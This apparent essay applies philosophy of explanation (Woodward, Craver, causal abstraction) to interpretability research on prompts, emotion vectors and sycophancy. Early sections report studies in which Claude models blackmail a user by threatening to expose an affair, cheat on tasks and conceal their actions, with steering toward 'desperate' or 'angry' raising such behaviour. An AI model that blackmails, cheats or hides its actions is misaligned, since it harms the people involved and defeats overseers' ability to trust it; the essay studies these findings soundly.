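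The paper claims that these representations influence the model's outputs, but not that they are the only influence or that the model feels anything. It leaves finding the other influences to future work. It defines "functional emotions" as patterns of behaviour that are modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion and mediated by representations of emotion concepts. The steering results do not establish mediation, because they do not measure how much of a prompt's effect passes through a coordinate. The closest evidence comes from runs without steering on six versions of the blackmail prompt, with fifty runs each. The versions that led to more blackmail also had higher "desperate" and lower "calm" coordinates. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because there were only six prompts and they differed in other ways too.

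### How far the relationship holds

Woodward agrees with Cummins that explanations don't need laws. In *Law and Explanation in Biology*, he argues that a generalisation can explain if it is invariant, meaning it continues to hold under some range of interventions and changes in circumstances. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the weight is too great. Below that limit, the relationship explains the spring's length, even though it is not a law of nature.

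The emotion vectors have limits of this kind. Steering towards "angry" made blackmail more common, but only up to a strength of about 2.5%. At 10%, the model became so furious in tone that it exposed the affair to the whole company, so it had nothing left to threaten to reveal.

The relationships may also differ between models. Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the emotion study on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model. Of 11 checks, 9 succeeded, including the response to changed numbers and the correlation with preferences, but steering behaved differently. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports a sharper failure for a vector that contrasts duty-based and consequence-based moral theories. In Mistral-7B, the vector shifted the model's moral reasoning as predicted but had no such effect on either of two political tests. In Gemma-2-9B, it did not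 even shift the moral reasoning. These results don't refute a causal claim about one model, since Woodward requires invariance only over some range, but a result from one model and one test gives little idea of how wide that range is.

A relationship can also fail to hold because the coordinate is a proxy for something else. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the model mainly represents situations, such as having few options left or being watched. People describe these situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would partly align with the directions that represent them. Suppose that cheating depends on a coordinate for "no honest way to succeed", whose direction has a cosine of 0.6 with "desperate". Steering along "desperate" by 10 would raise that coordinate by 6, and the model would cheat more even if desperation itself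 had no effect.

Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model, desperation rose before it cheated on a task, but in other tests positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more common and negative ones made them rarer. Perfectionism, which is not an emotion, had the same restraining effect as paranoia. Peiris argues that a change of situation explains this pattern more simply than a separate emotional story for each kind of misbehaviour. Peiris's argument from the original study is less convincing. Steering towards "desperate" in that study increased cheating without making the text sound desperate, and Peiris takes this as evidence that desperation did not cause the cheating. But people can act out of desperation while sounding composed, and a model trained on their writing may have learned the same pattern.

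Even if Peiris is right, changing the "desperate" coordinate still changes how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheats. But the explanation that it cheats because of something like desperation would be wrong, and predictions based on it would fail where the emotion and the situation do not occur together. Peiris proposes examining such cases, starting with episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. Anthropic had analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoder features but had not reported the emotion coordinates.

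### Direct and indirect effects

To measure how much of a prompt's effect passes through the coordinate, researchers can use definitions from statistics. Let Y(p, q) be the rate at which the model agrees with false claims when it receives prompt p and researchers set the coordinate to the value it has under prompt q. Write N for a neutral prompt and I for an instruction to agree. Y(N, N) and Y(I, I) are then the rates in natural runs, and

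total effect = Y(I, I) − Y(N, N)

indirect effect = Y(N, I) − Y(N, N)

direct effect = Y(I, N) − Y(N, N)

The indirect effect is the effect the instruction has through the coordinate alone. The direct effect is the effect that remains when the coordinate is held at its neutral value. It is "direct" only in that it bypasses this coordinate at the layer and tokens where the researchers set it, and it may still pass through many other steps.

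Take an invented case in which agreement is 20% under the neutral prompt and 80% under the instruction.

| Prompt | Coordinate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Its own | 20% |
| Neutral | From the instruction run | 35% |
| Instruction | From the neutral run | 65% |
| Instruction | Its own | 80% |
| Neutral | Steered by three times the natural shift | 80% |

The total effect is 60 percentage points. Moving the instruction run's coordinate into the neutral run adds 15 points, a quarter of the total, and the reverse swap removes the same amount. The direct effect is 65 − 20 = 45 points.

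The two swaps can give different results. Suppose the instruction works by two routes, either of which is enough to bring agreement to 80%. Moving the coordinate into the neutral run would then produce the whole effect, but taking it out of the instruction run would change nothing, because the other route would still work. If the model needed both routes, moving the coordinate in would do nothing, and taking it out would remove the whole effect. A researcher who reported only one swap could conclude that the coordinate explained all of the effect or none of it, depending on which swap they chose.

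The last row of the table shows why steering is a poor substitute. Three quarters of the instruction's effect does not go through the coordinate, yet strong steering on a neutral prompt yields the same 80% agreement as the instruction. If agreement rose linearly with the coordinate, three times the natural shift would give only 20 + 3 × 15 = 65%, but responses are often steeper than that in places, and strong steering can create activations that no prompt would produce. Researchers can therefore fully control a behaviour through a coordinate that mediates only a small part of a prompt's effect on it.

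An interventionist can accept both findings, because they concern different hypothetical changes. The model would have agreed if the coordinate had been much higher, and it would mostly have agreed under the instruction even if the coordinate had stayed where it was. The second finding is more relevant because the aim is to explain the difference in behaviour between two prompts. Later experiments on sycophancy and refusal directly measure how much of such a difference a direction accounts for.

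### Confidence and the decision not to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) use mediation analysis to study when models decline to answer. They gave models factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they built a direction from 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They then steered the model along this direction on 500 other questions. The model abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

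To find out how the steering worked, they fitted a statistical model with two mediators. One was the shift in confidence, defined as the change in the probability of the most likely answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. The other was the shift in policy, or how much more or less readily the language model abstained at a given level of confidence. The indirect effect through a mediator is a × b, where a is the effect of the steering on the mediator and b is the effect of the mediator on the outcome. For confidence, b was −5.15 and a × b was −0.55, or 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. The shift in policy accounted for another 26.2%.

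These shares add up to more than 93% of the total effect, and the estimated direct effect of −0.32 is another 39%. The three parts exceed 100% because the analysis used logistic regression, in which, as Kumaran and colleagues point out, effects do not simply add.

A more serious problem is that the mediator, the confidence shift, is almost the same measurement as the choice it is supposed to explain. Gemma always chose the most probable of the five options, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. Without steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25, a gap of 0.12. For a question with that gap, the model abstains if the confidence shift is below −0.12 and answers if it is above. The mediator and the starting gap therefore determine the choice, whatever the steering did inside the model. This is close to the vacuous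 explanation that Franklin-Hall warns about. The researchers also studied steering rather than a prompt, and they measured the mediator without holding it fixed.

Other parts of the study are more useful for explaining prompting effects. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than T% confident, and varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They measured its confidence in each answer in an earlier run, where it couldn't abstain, so the measure did not simply reflect the later choice. Both the instructed threshold and the earlier confidence strongly predicted abstention, and their effects were about equally large. One extra percentage point of confidence offset a 1.8-point rise in the threshold. GPT-4o was also cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained about half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

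This is a good example of a coarse explanation. We can use it to work out how often the model would have abstained if the prompt had set a different threshold or the model had been less sure, without referring to attention heads. The researchers set the threshold themselves, so its effect is well established. But they could only observe GPT-4o's confidence, so an interventionist would regard confidence as a likely cause rather than a demonstrated one.

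The explanation does not apply unchanged to other models. With the same wording, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them brought abstention above 80% when the threshold was 100%. Confidence and a threshold alone cannot explain why only some wordings work.

### Causes without mechanisms

Critics object that this approach identifies causes but not mechanisms. Someone who knows that a switch controls a lamp can explain why the lamp came on without knowing how the wiring works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability presumably want to understand the model's equivalent of the wiring.

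Woodward would reply that it depends on the question. If the coordinate satisfies conditional independence, once we know its value, nothing else about the prompt affects the answer. The attention heads that set the coordinate explain how it got its value, but they add nothing to the claim that the model would have answered differently if the value had been different. Similarly, a chemist who knows the charge of a nucleus does not need to study its internal workings.

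But that treatment of the coordinate isn't justified in the invented case. When the coordinate has the value it takes under the instruction, the model agrees 35% of the time after the neutral prompt and 80% of the time after the instruction. The prompt still makes a large difference when the coordinate is held fixed, so the coordinate is too coarse to explain the whole effect. Woodward's own reason for stopping at a coarse variable therefore requires interventionists to measure mediation.

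The critics are right that a causal relationship can fail unexpectedly when its mechanism is unknown. Nobody could have predicted from the steering results at low strengths that anger would stop producing blackmail at higher strengths, or from GPT-4o's behaviour that Gemma would ignore the same instruction. Researchers can find such limits by trial and error, but knowing how the parts work might let them predict them.

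### The test an interventionist should require

For the subtraction example, researchers should choose a layer early enough that the coordinate is not just a measure of the model's preference for "5" over "6". They should then replace the coordinate's value in the agreeing runs with its value from the correcting runs, and vice versa. The swap has to cover every token from which later layers could read the difference, or the instruction's influence may bypass it. They should report both shares and the total effect. Steering at several times the natural shift may be useful for controlling the model, but it should not count towards either share.

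They should also raise the coordinate to the same value in different ways. A user's claim to be a mathematics professor might raise it as much as the agreeing prompt does, and so might a request to be polite. If the model gives in equally often in all these cases, the coordinate is a well-defined cause. Otherwise, "raising the sycophancy coordinate" is ambiguous in the same way as "raising total cholesterol", because the effect depends on how it is raised. Swapping the coordinates of overlapping directions, such as warmth, would show whether sycophancy is the right name for it, and testing new sums and wordings would show how far the relationship extends.

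If most of the effect passes through the coordinate in both swaps, and the other checks succeed, an interventionist can say that the agreeing prompt produced the answer 5 by raising the coordinate. This explanation doesn't require listing any of the model's parts. If only a quarter of the effect passes through the coordinate, the coordinate explains only that quarter.

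## The view that an explanation must show the parts and their organisation

Snell's law gives the angle at which a beam of light bends when it passes from water into glass. We can use it to answer Woodward's what-if questions, such as how the angle would change if we tilted the beam or used a different kind of glass. The philosopher Carl Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), accepts this but argues that the law still doesn't explain why light bends at all. To explain that, we would need to know what happens inside the water and the glass.

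Craver is one of the new mechanists, philosophers who hold that explaining a phenomenon usually means describing the mechanism behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* traces the earliest clear statement of their view to a 1993 book by William Bechtel and Robert Richardson. A new mechanist can accept that an agreeing prompt acts through the sycophancy coordinate and still want to know which parts of the model raise the coordinate, which parts respond to it, and how they work together.

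### Entities and activities

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. One of the paper's examples is how sodium enters a nerve cell through proteins in its membrane called sodium channels. When the voltage across the membrane rises, it repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped section of the protein. This section turns and opens a pore, and sodium ions (charged atoms) flow into the cell.

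In a diagram of a mechanism such as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and an arrow whose activity is unknown is a gap in the explanation. "The agreeing prompt raised the sycophancy coordinate, which made the model answer 5" has two such gaps, because it doesn't say how the prompt raised the coordinate or how the coordinate led to the answer. The coordinate is also a property of an activation, as charge is a property of an ion, rather than a part that does something. Machamer and colleagues make a similar point about medicine when they say that pneumonia is cleared up by what penicillin does, not by penicillin as such. In a transformer, the parts that do things include attention heads and MLP neurons. Their activities include copying information from one token position to another and adding to the residual stream.

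Craver gives a practical reason for filling in the arrows. He describes experiments in which Daniel Povinelli taught chimpanzees to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. When the tube had a trap in its floor, three of seven chimpanzees learned to insert the stick at the end that avoided it. Povinelli then turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless, and the chimpanzees went on avoiding it. They had learned a rule that worked, but they did not understand the trap well enough to see when the rule was no longer needed. A researcher who knows only that raising the coordinate makes a model agree may likewise be unable to tell whether it will still do so when the type of prompt changes.

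### From description to mechanism

Craver calls an account that only reproduces a phenomenon's inputs and outputs a phenomenal model. A mechanism sketch describes some of the parts and activities but leaves gaps. A how-possibly model is a conjecture about parts that could produce the phenomenon, and a how-actually model describes the parts that really do. For instance, a person can multiply numbers with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply that way.

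Daniel Weiskopf, in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011), distinguishes how complete an account is from how well it matches the real mechanism. A sketch can be correct in what it includes, and a detailed conjecture can be wrong throughout. The accounts below are invented examples for the subtraction.

| Kind of account | Example |
|---|---|
| Phenomenal model | Agreeing instructions raise the coordinate, and the model answers 5 more often as it rises. |
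| Mechanism sketch | Some attention heads carry the instruction forward, and unidentified components turn it into a preference for "5". |
| How-possibly model | Heads copy the user's "5", MLPs compute 6, and the instruction changes how much each counts in the final scores. |
| How-actually model | The same account, with the heads and neurons identified and experiments showing that they do this in natural runs. |

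Craver warns that "filler terms" such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can hide gaps in an explanation. They are harmless as placeholders for future work, but they give an illusion of understanding once people forget that is what they are. In "the model encodes the instruction as sycophancy", "encodes" is a filler term unless someone can say what the encoding consists of.

David Kaplan and Craver turn these distinctions into a requirement in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its variables plausibly correspond to parts of the mechanism, their activities or their properties, and the mathematical relations between the variables plausibly correspond to causal relations in the system. A coordinate easily meets part of this requirement, since it is a measurable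 property of a real activation. It is harder to show that the activation's value is a step in producing the answer, and that a formula linking the two describes the causal path between them.

### The equations for the nerve impulse

Philosophers have tested this requirement mainly on a model from 1952. In that year the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse, a brief spike in the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. At rest, the voltage is about −60 to −70 millivolts. During an impulse, sodium ions flow in and raise it to about +35 millivolts, and then potassium ions flow out and bring it back down. Hodgkin and Huxley, who worked on a giant nerve fibre in the squid, wrote the total current I across the membrane as

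I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_L(V − V_L)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, where V is the voltage and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other three terms are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak. Each is a conductance (how easily the ions can cross) multiplied by a driving force, which depends on how far the voltage is from the value at which those ions have no net tendency to move. G_K and G_Na are the maximum conductances for potassium and sodium. The numbers n, m and h vary between 0 and 1 with voltage and time. If n rises from 0.5 to 0.9, n⁴ rises from about 0.06 to 0.66, and the potassium conductance grows more than tenfold.

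Hodgkin and Huxley's equations predicted the size and timing of the nerve impulse very accurately, but the two knew very little about ion channels. They chose the formulas for n, m and h because these fitted the measurements and were easy to calculate with. They did suggest a physical interpretation in which potassium can cross the membrane only where four particles have moved into place. If each particle is in place with probability n, independently of the others, all four are in place with probability n⁴. But they said that the equations' success was no evidence for this mechanism, and that equations of a very different form would probably have worked equally well.

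Craver agrees with Hodgkin and Huxley that their equations describe how the conductances change but not why. Other researchers had to find the mechanism, and at first even the word "channel" was a filler term. At meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used it to declare that it had no mechanistic implications. The word became accepted as researchers isolated the channel proteins, worked out their sequences, altered them and recorded the currents through them. Potassium channels turned out to have four subunits, but these do not travel across the membrane as Hodgkin and Huxley had imagined.

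Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley’s Achievement?*, replies that Craver relies on only part of what Hodgkin and Huxley wrote. Immediately after their warning, they said that the changes in conductance they had measured were "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" that the equations fitted. On Levy's reading, they treated the membrane as a large collection of gates that open and close independently, so the total conductance is the sum of the conductances of the open gates. Each gate opens at random, but the total is smooth because there are so many gates. With 10,000 gates that each have a 30% chance of being open, about 3,000 are open at any moment, with a standard deviation of about 46.

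Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this picture. Warming the nerve changed how fast the conductance rose but not its maximum, as expected if temperature affected the gates' speed but not their number. Recordings from single sodium channels, published in 1980, showed currents jumping between on and off. These recordings did not require knowing the channels' structure. Levy therefore distinguishes a sketch, which lacks details that would improve it, from an abstraction, which omits details that don't matter to the question. He regards the equations as an abstraction.

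Other philosophers defend the equations on causal grounds. Woodward (2014), in *Explanation in Neurobiology*, argues that, whatever the molecular details, they explain the impulse because they show how it would differ if the quantities it depends on were different. Marcel Weber (2008), in *Causes without Mechanisms*, argues that the model is modular, roughly meaning that one of its relationships can change while the others stay the same. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, also considers the model causal and thinks Craver misreads the original paper.

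Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify which fact needs explaining. Sodium enters before potassium leaves, which explains why the voltage rises and then falls, and the shape of the channel proteins adds little to that explanation. But the equations only restate the measurements when the question is why the membrane lets in more sodium as the voltage rises. Levy accepts that they do little to answer this second question. Craver accepts that the equations, together with what Hodgkin and Huxley knew about membranes and ions, amount to a partial explanation.

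### Adding up a coordinate

If researchers plotted the sycophancy coordinate against the probability of "5" and fitted a curve to the points, they would be choosing the curve because it fits, as with the formulas for n, m and h. Another direction and another curve might fit just as well. Even Levy's defence would not make the curve an explanation. Hodgkin and Huxley divided the current into parts they could manipulate separately, and they predicted the impulse from measurements made at fixed voltages. A single coordinate isn't divided into parts in this way, and it doesn't show how smaller events inside the model add up to it.

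Researchers can supply part of what is missing, because every layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream. The coordinate after layer ℓ is therefore a sum:

v · h(ℓ) = v · h(0) + Σ [v · attention(k) + v · MLP(k)], for k from 1 to ℓ

In most current models, h(0), the activation before the first layer, depends only on the token at that position. The last token before the reply is the same under both prompts, so the contribution of h(0) cancels when we subtract one run's coordinate from the other's. This leaves one contribution from each MLP and one from each attention layer, and we can divide each attention layer's contribution among its heads.

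In the earlier example with two-number activations, the coordinate was 3 under the agreeing prompt and −1 under the correcting prompt. Suppose one attention head contributes 3 to this difference of 4, a later MLP contributes 2, and a second head contributes −1. This looks much like Levy's account of the membrane, in which many small contributions make up a total.

The resemblance is limited because a model's components, unlike ion channels, do not act independently of one another. The MLP may contribute its 2 points only because the first head changed its input. If so, giving that head the output it has under the correcting prompt would remove 5 points instead of 3. Craver argues that a mechanism is more than the sum of its parts' properties because what it does depends on how the parts are arranged. Researchers can use a list of contributions to the coordinate to decide where to look for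 the parts, but they still have to find out how each contribution depends on the earlier ones.

### Deciding which parts belong

Many components are necessary for an answer but are not part of what explains it. A person whose heart stops cannot do subtraction, but the heart is not part of the mechanism of subtraction. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposes a test, called mutual manipulability, to separate background conditions from parts of the mechanism. A component belongs to the mechanism for a phenomenon if it is part of the system, some intervention on the component changes the phenomenon, and some intervention on the phenomenon changes the component. Sodium channels pass this test for the nerve impulse, because blocking them with the poison tetrodotoxin prevents the impulse, and triggering an impulse by injecting current into the cell opens them. The heart fails the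 last condition, at least roughly, because giving someone a subtraction problem has little effect on it.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that the second half cannot be carried out as stated. If a phenomenon consists of the activities of its parts, nobody can change the phenomenon without changing at least one part in the same act. Such a change alters the parts directly as well as the whole, which breaks Woodward's condition that an intervention produce its effect only through the thing intervened on.

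Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich revised the account in 2021. They accept that experimenters don't literally intervene on the mechanism as a whole. Someone who injects current into a nerve cell changes the mechanism's input and then observes a component. On the revised account, a component belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the input and the output, and the two kinds of experiment are evidence that it does.

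The revision suits prompting effects well because the input and output are easy to identify. Researchers switch the instruction and see whether an attention head's output changes, then change the head's output and see whether the answer changes. Removing a head that only keeps the reply grammatical would affect the answer, but that head might work identically under both instructions. It would then be part of the background to the contrast between 5 and 6.

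Passing both experiments separately is not quite enough because, as with strong steering, a large change to a component may alter the answer even if the smaller change produced by the prompt would not. The intervention therefore has to cover the same range of values that the prompt produces in the component.

### Two meanings of "mechanistic"

The word "mechanistic" in "mechanistic interpretability" does not always refer to mechanisms in the philosophers' sense. Williams and colleagues note that some people use "mechanistic interpretability" for the research community that grew up around a series of articles on circuits in the online journal Distill and later work at Anthropic. Williams and colleagues use it more broadly, for any search for the mechanisms by which a model works.

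Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also use the term "mechanistic interpretability" broadly. They describe the field as a research strategy borrowed from the life sciences, in which researchers combine many methods to find a trained network's working parts and how those parts are organised. They include representation engineering, a family of methods for locating high-level concepts in a model, although its developers presented it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. On this usage, a study of a concept direction can belong to the field without describing a mechanism.

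Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a stricter definition with four conditions. The explanation must be about the network itself, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, and not a larger system that includes search tools or other software. It must refer to things that exist in the network, not convenient fictions. It must follow the process step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps, and it must be falsifiable. An explanation that cites only a sycophancy coordinate can meet the first and last conditions, and perhaps the second, but it fails the third because it leaves out the steps between cause and effect.

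Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations too. Craver's sticks with logarithmic scales would be behaviourally faithful to someone who multiplies well, but not explanatorily faithful.

Philosophers' favourite example of a successful mechanistic explanation is a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues found a group of neurons in it that respond to curves. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes the work using three steps familiar from biology. Researchers break a capacity down into simpler ones (decomposition), find the components that carry out each one (localisation), and sometimes build a working model from what they have learned (recomposition). Olah's team traced the connections from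 the curve neurons back to the input and found that early units detect simple stripes and edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into curves. The circuit covers five layers and about 50,000 parameters.

To test whether the neurons responded to curves in general or only to particular curved objects, the team showed the network artificial curves with different colours and fillings. The neurons responded to all of them. The team then set the weights of an empty network by hand, following the structure they had found in the original's weights, and it responded to images in much the same way as the original. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, meaning one that a false account would very probably have failed. Matching responses alone would show only how a network might detect curves, but the evidence is stronger here because the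 copy's structure came from the original.

### Before and after the direction

A mechanism for the subtraction would have to start at the words of the instruction. Researchers would need to identify the attention heads that carry the instruction's influence to the reply, say what makes them attend to the instruction, and show what they copy. They would also need to use the sum above to find the components that add to the sycophancy coordinate, and test which of them depend on those heads. Researchers have tried to trace such routes for prompts that contain worked examples.

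After the direction, something has to respond to the coordinate. Take a neuron in a later MLP. Leaving aside some rescaling, it multiplies the activation h by a list of weights r. Splitting h into its part along v, which has coordinate z, and the remainder gives

r · h = r · (h − zv) + z(r · v)

The last term is the coordinate's contribution. If r · v is 2, raising z by 4 raises the neuron's input by 8. If r · v is 0, the neuron cannot respond to the coordinate directly, however large the shift. Attention heads also read the residual stream through weights, so researchers can look for heads that respond to the coordinate in a similar way. A large r · v shows only that a neuron could respond, because the neuron may stay switched off under both prompts and pass nothing on.

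In the last stage, the copied "5" competes with the computed 6, and something that responds to the coordinate would have to change the balance between them. At least two accounts would predict the same answers. The agreeing instruction might strengthen the copied "5" without affecting the arithmetic, or it might interfere with the arithmetic so that the model never properly computes 6.

Craver's discussion of the nerve impulse suggests how to choose between such accounts. When a sodium channel opens, a very small amount of charge moves within the protein. This "gating charge" seems to do nothing for the cell, but any correct account of the channel has to allow for it, and it matches the charge on the turning corkscrew. A by-product can distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. In the subtraction, the by-product could be the support for "6" in the middle layers. If the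 instruction only strengthens the copied "5", that support should be about as strong under the agreeing prompt as under the correcting one. If the instruction interferes with the arithmetic, the support should be weaker under the agreeing prompt.

A mechanistic explanation also has to account for the conditions that prevent the effect. Biologists who understand the nerve impulse can explain why tetrodotoxin stops it. Researchers who understood how a prompt makes a model agree with false claims could explain why it fails in some cases, for example if the model accepts that 18 − 12 is 5 but not that it is 500.

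### Whether networks have natural parts

Some critics doubt that a neural network has parts in the required sense. Biologists can purify an ion channel, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that neurons, attention heads and individual weights often fail to match any recognisable function. Researchers instead use more abstract parts, but these depend on the researchers' choices. When they train a sparse autoencoder to find features, one set of choices may yield a single feature where another yields several.

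There is even more freedom in choosing directions as parts. The activation (3, 2) has coordinates 3 and 2 along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), it has coordinates 3.4 and −1.2, which describe it just as completely. An activation with thousands of numbers can be split into coordinates in endless ways, so the fact that a split is possible does not show that any of the coordinates is a working part.

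In a second paper from 2016, *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall argues that this is a problem for the new mechanists in general. They say an explanation must describe the right parts at the right level, but she thinks they have not given standards strict enough to exclude bad choices.

Kästner and Crook argue that systems can be more or less decomposable, and that only experiments can show how decomposable a particular network is. A single working part can be spread across many neurons. Williams and colleagues go further and reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Mechanisms in biology contain smaller mechanisms, and which level matters depends on what the researchers are trying to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that there is a unique idealised explanation of a model's behaviour that practical explanations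 should aim to match. This disagreement matters less in practice, because one researcher can describe a computation in terms of individual attention heads while another treats a group of heads as a unit, and both can be right about what happens when someone changes the heads' outputs.

Craver's standards for real parts exclude many candidates, even if they don't single out one decomposition. A real part has a stable set of properties. Researchers can detect it by several independent methods and use it to change other parts. It exists in the conditions the explanation is about, not just in contrived ones, and it is relevant to the phenomenon.

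Sodium channels meet all of these standards. Sycophancy directions meet them less well on present evidence. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu use different directions for the end of the prompt and for the response, so it is unclear whether both belong to the same part. Strong steering may also produce its effects by creating conditions that never arise in natural runs. An attention head is easier to identify as a part, because the architecture already separates its output from the outputs of other heads. But a head can have several functions, and the function that matters for the subtraction may be spread over many heads.

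### How much detail is enough

The other common objection is that the demand for mechanisms has no natural end. Ion channels consist of atoms, and atoms of smaller particles. Machamer and colleagues reply that researchers in every field stop at parts and activities they treat as unproblematic. Molecular biologists stop at molecules and chemical bonds and seldom need quantum physics. Rabiza says the same of neural networks, where the stopping point depends on practical considerations and on what the people asking want to know.

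The objection is stronger for neural networks, because the full detail is already available. Anyone with the weights can list every multiplication and addition between the prompt and the answer 5. The list would have no gaps, yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that people who have all of this information still don't understand the model. They connect understanding with compression, meaning a shorter description that captures the regularities in what the model does. A good explanation therefore has to leave out some detail as well as fill gaps.

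Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, criticises Kaplan and Craver's claim that models explain better as they include more relevant detail. Her counterexample is a simple mathematical model that applies to many neurons with different molecular make-ups. It can explain why they all start firing in the same way precisely because it omits their differences. Weiskopf likewise argues that models of how people recognise and categorise objects can explain without being mechanistic. The corresponding case for prompts would be an account of why very different language models all give in to a user who insists, and it should leave out the attention heads of any one model.

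Craver and Kaplan answered in 2020, in *Are More Details Better?*, that they had only ever meant relevant details, and that relevance depends on a contrast. A detail is relevant if it makes a difference to whether one outcome occurs rather than another. This is better than letting each field's habits decide where to stop adding detail, because experiments can settle whether a detail makes a difference. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers must still decide how precise an explanation needs to be, since someone who wants to guarantee a model's safety needs more precision than someone who wants to adjust its tone.

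In the subtraction example, suppose researchers find that one attention head copies the user's "5" forward more strongly under the instruction to agree. They could then ask which numbers in the head's output carry the "5". If changing those numbers separately affects the model's answer only through the strength of the copied "5", they don't need to divide the head further. If half of the numbers carry the "5" and the other half carry the instruction, the head contains two parts, and the explanation has to include both.

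## The view that an explanation is a simple algorithm the network can be shown to carry out

Two computers with different chips can run the same payroll program. If both underpay everyone who works on a Sunday, an engineer can explain the mistake by pointing to a line of the program, and the explanation holds for both machines. Some researchers look for explanations of this kind in neural networks. In the subtraction example, they would want a simple algorithm that turns an instruction, a user's claim and an arithmetic problem into an answer, along with evidence that the model carries it out.

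It is hard to get evidence that a network carries out an algorithm, because nobody wrote its program as code that we could read. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose to get this evidence from causal abstraction, a relation in which a simple causal model and a detailed one give the same results under matching interventions. Like Woodward, they think explanations answer what-if questions, but they use an algorithm to choose the questions.

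### Intervening and translating

Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from other variables. Their example is a circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each of which is 0 or 1. The variable B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are the same and 0 if they differ. B₂ compares A₃ and A₄ in the same way, and the output C compares B₁ and B₂. Each comparison is an XNOR gate. The circuit solves a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees, who see two pairs of objects and have to indicate whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does.

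Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value. If we set B₂ to 1, for example, A₃ and A₄ no longer affect the output.

Now take a detailed model L, such as a neural network, and a simple one H, such as the circuit. Two maps connect them. The map τ translates the state of L into a state of H, and the map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Write Run(L) for the values that all of L's variables take when it runs, and Lᵢ for L after an intervention i. The two models have to satisfy

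τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the circuit. If both routes always lead to the same result, we can use the circuit to predict how the network will respond to any of these interventions.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition does not specify where in L each variable of H is represented. A stricter relation, constructive abstraction, gives each variable of H its own group of variables in L, with no overlap between groups, and a rule for reading that variable's value from its group. Some of L's variables may belong to no group.

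### A network that compares pairs

Geiger and colleagues give a small network that implements the circuit. It has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units and one output. Each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. The units in the first hidden layer are

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

and those in the second are

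k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄

The output is y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄). (The paper prints the two weights of 0.99 without minus signs, but the example works only with them.)

The units h₁ and h₂ together form B₁, which is 1 when they are equal. They are equal only when both are zero, which means x₁ and x₂ are the same. Likewise, h₃ and h₄ form B₂. The output y forms C, which is 1 when y is zero. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

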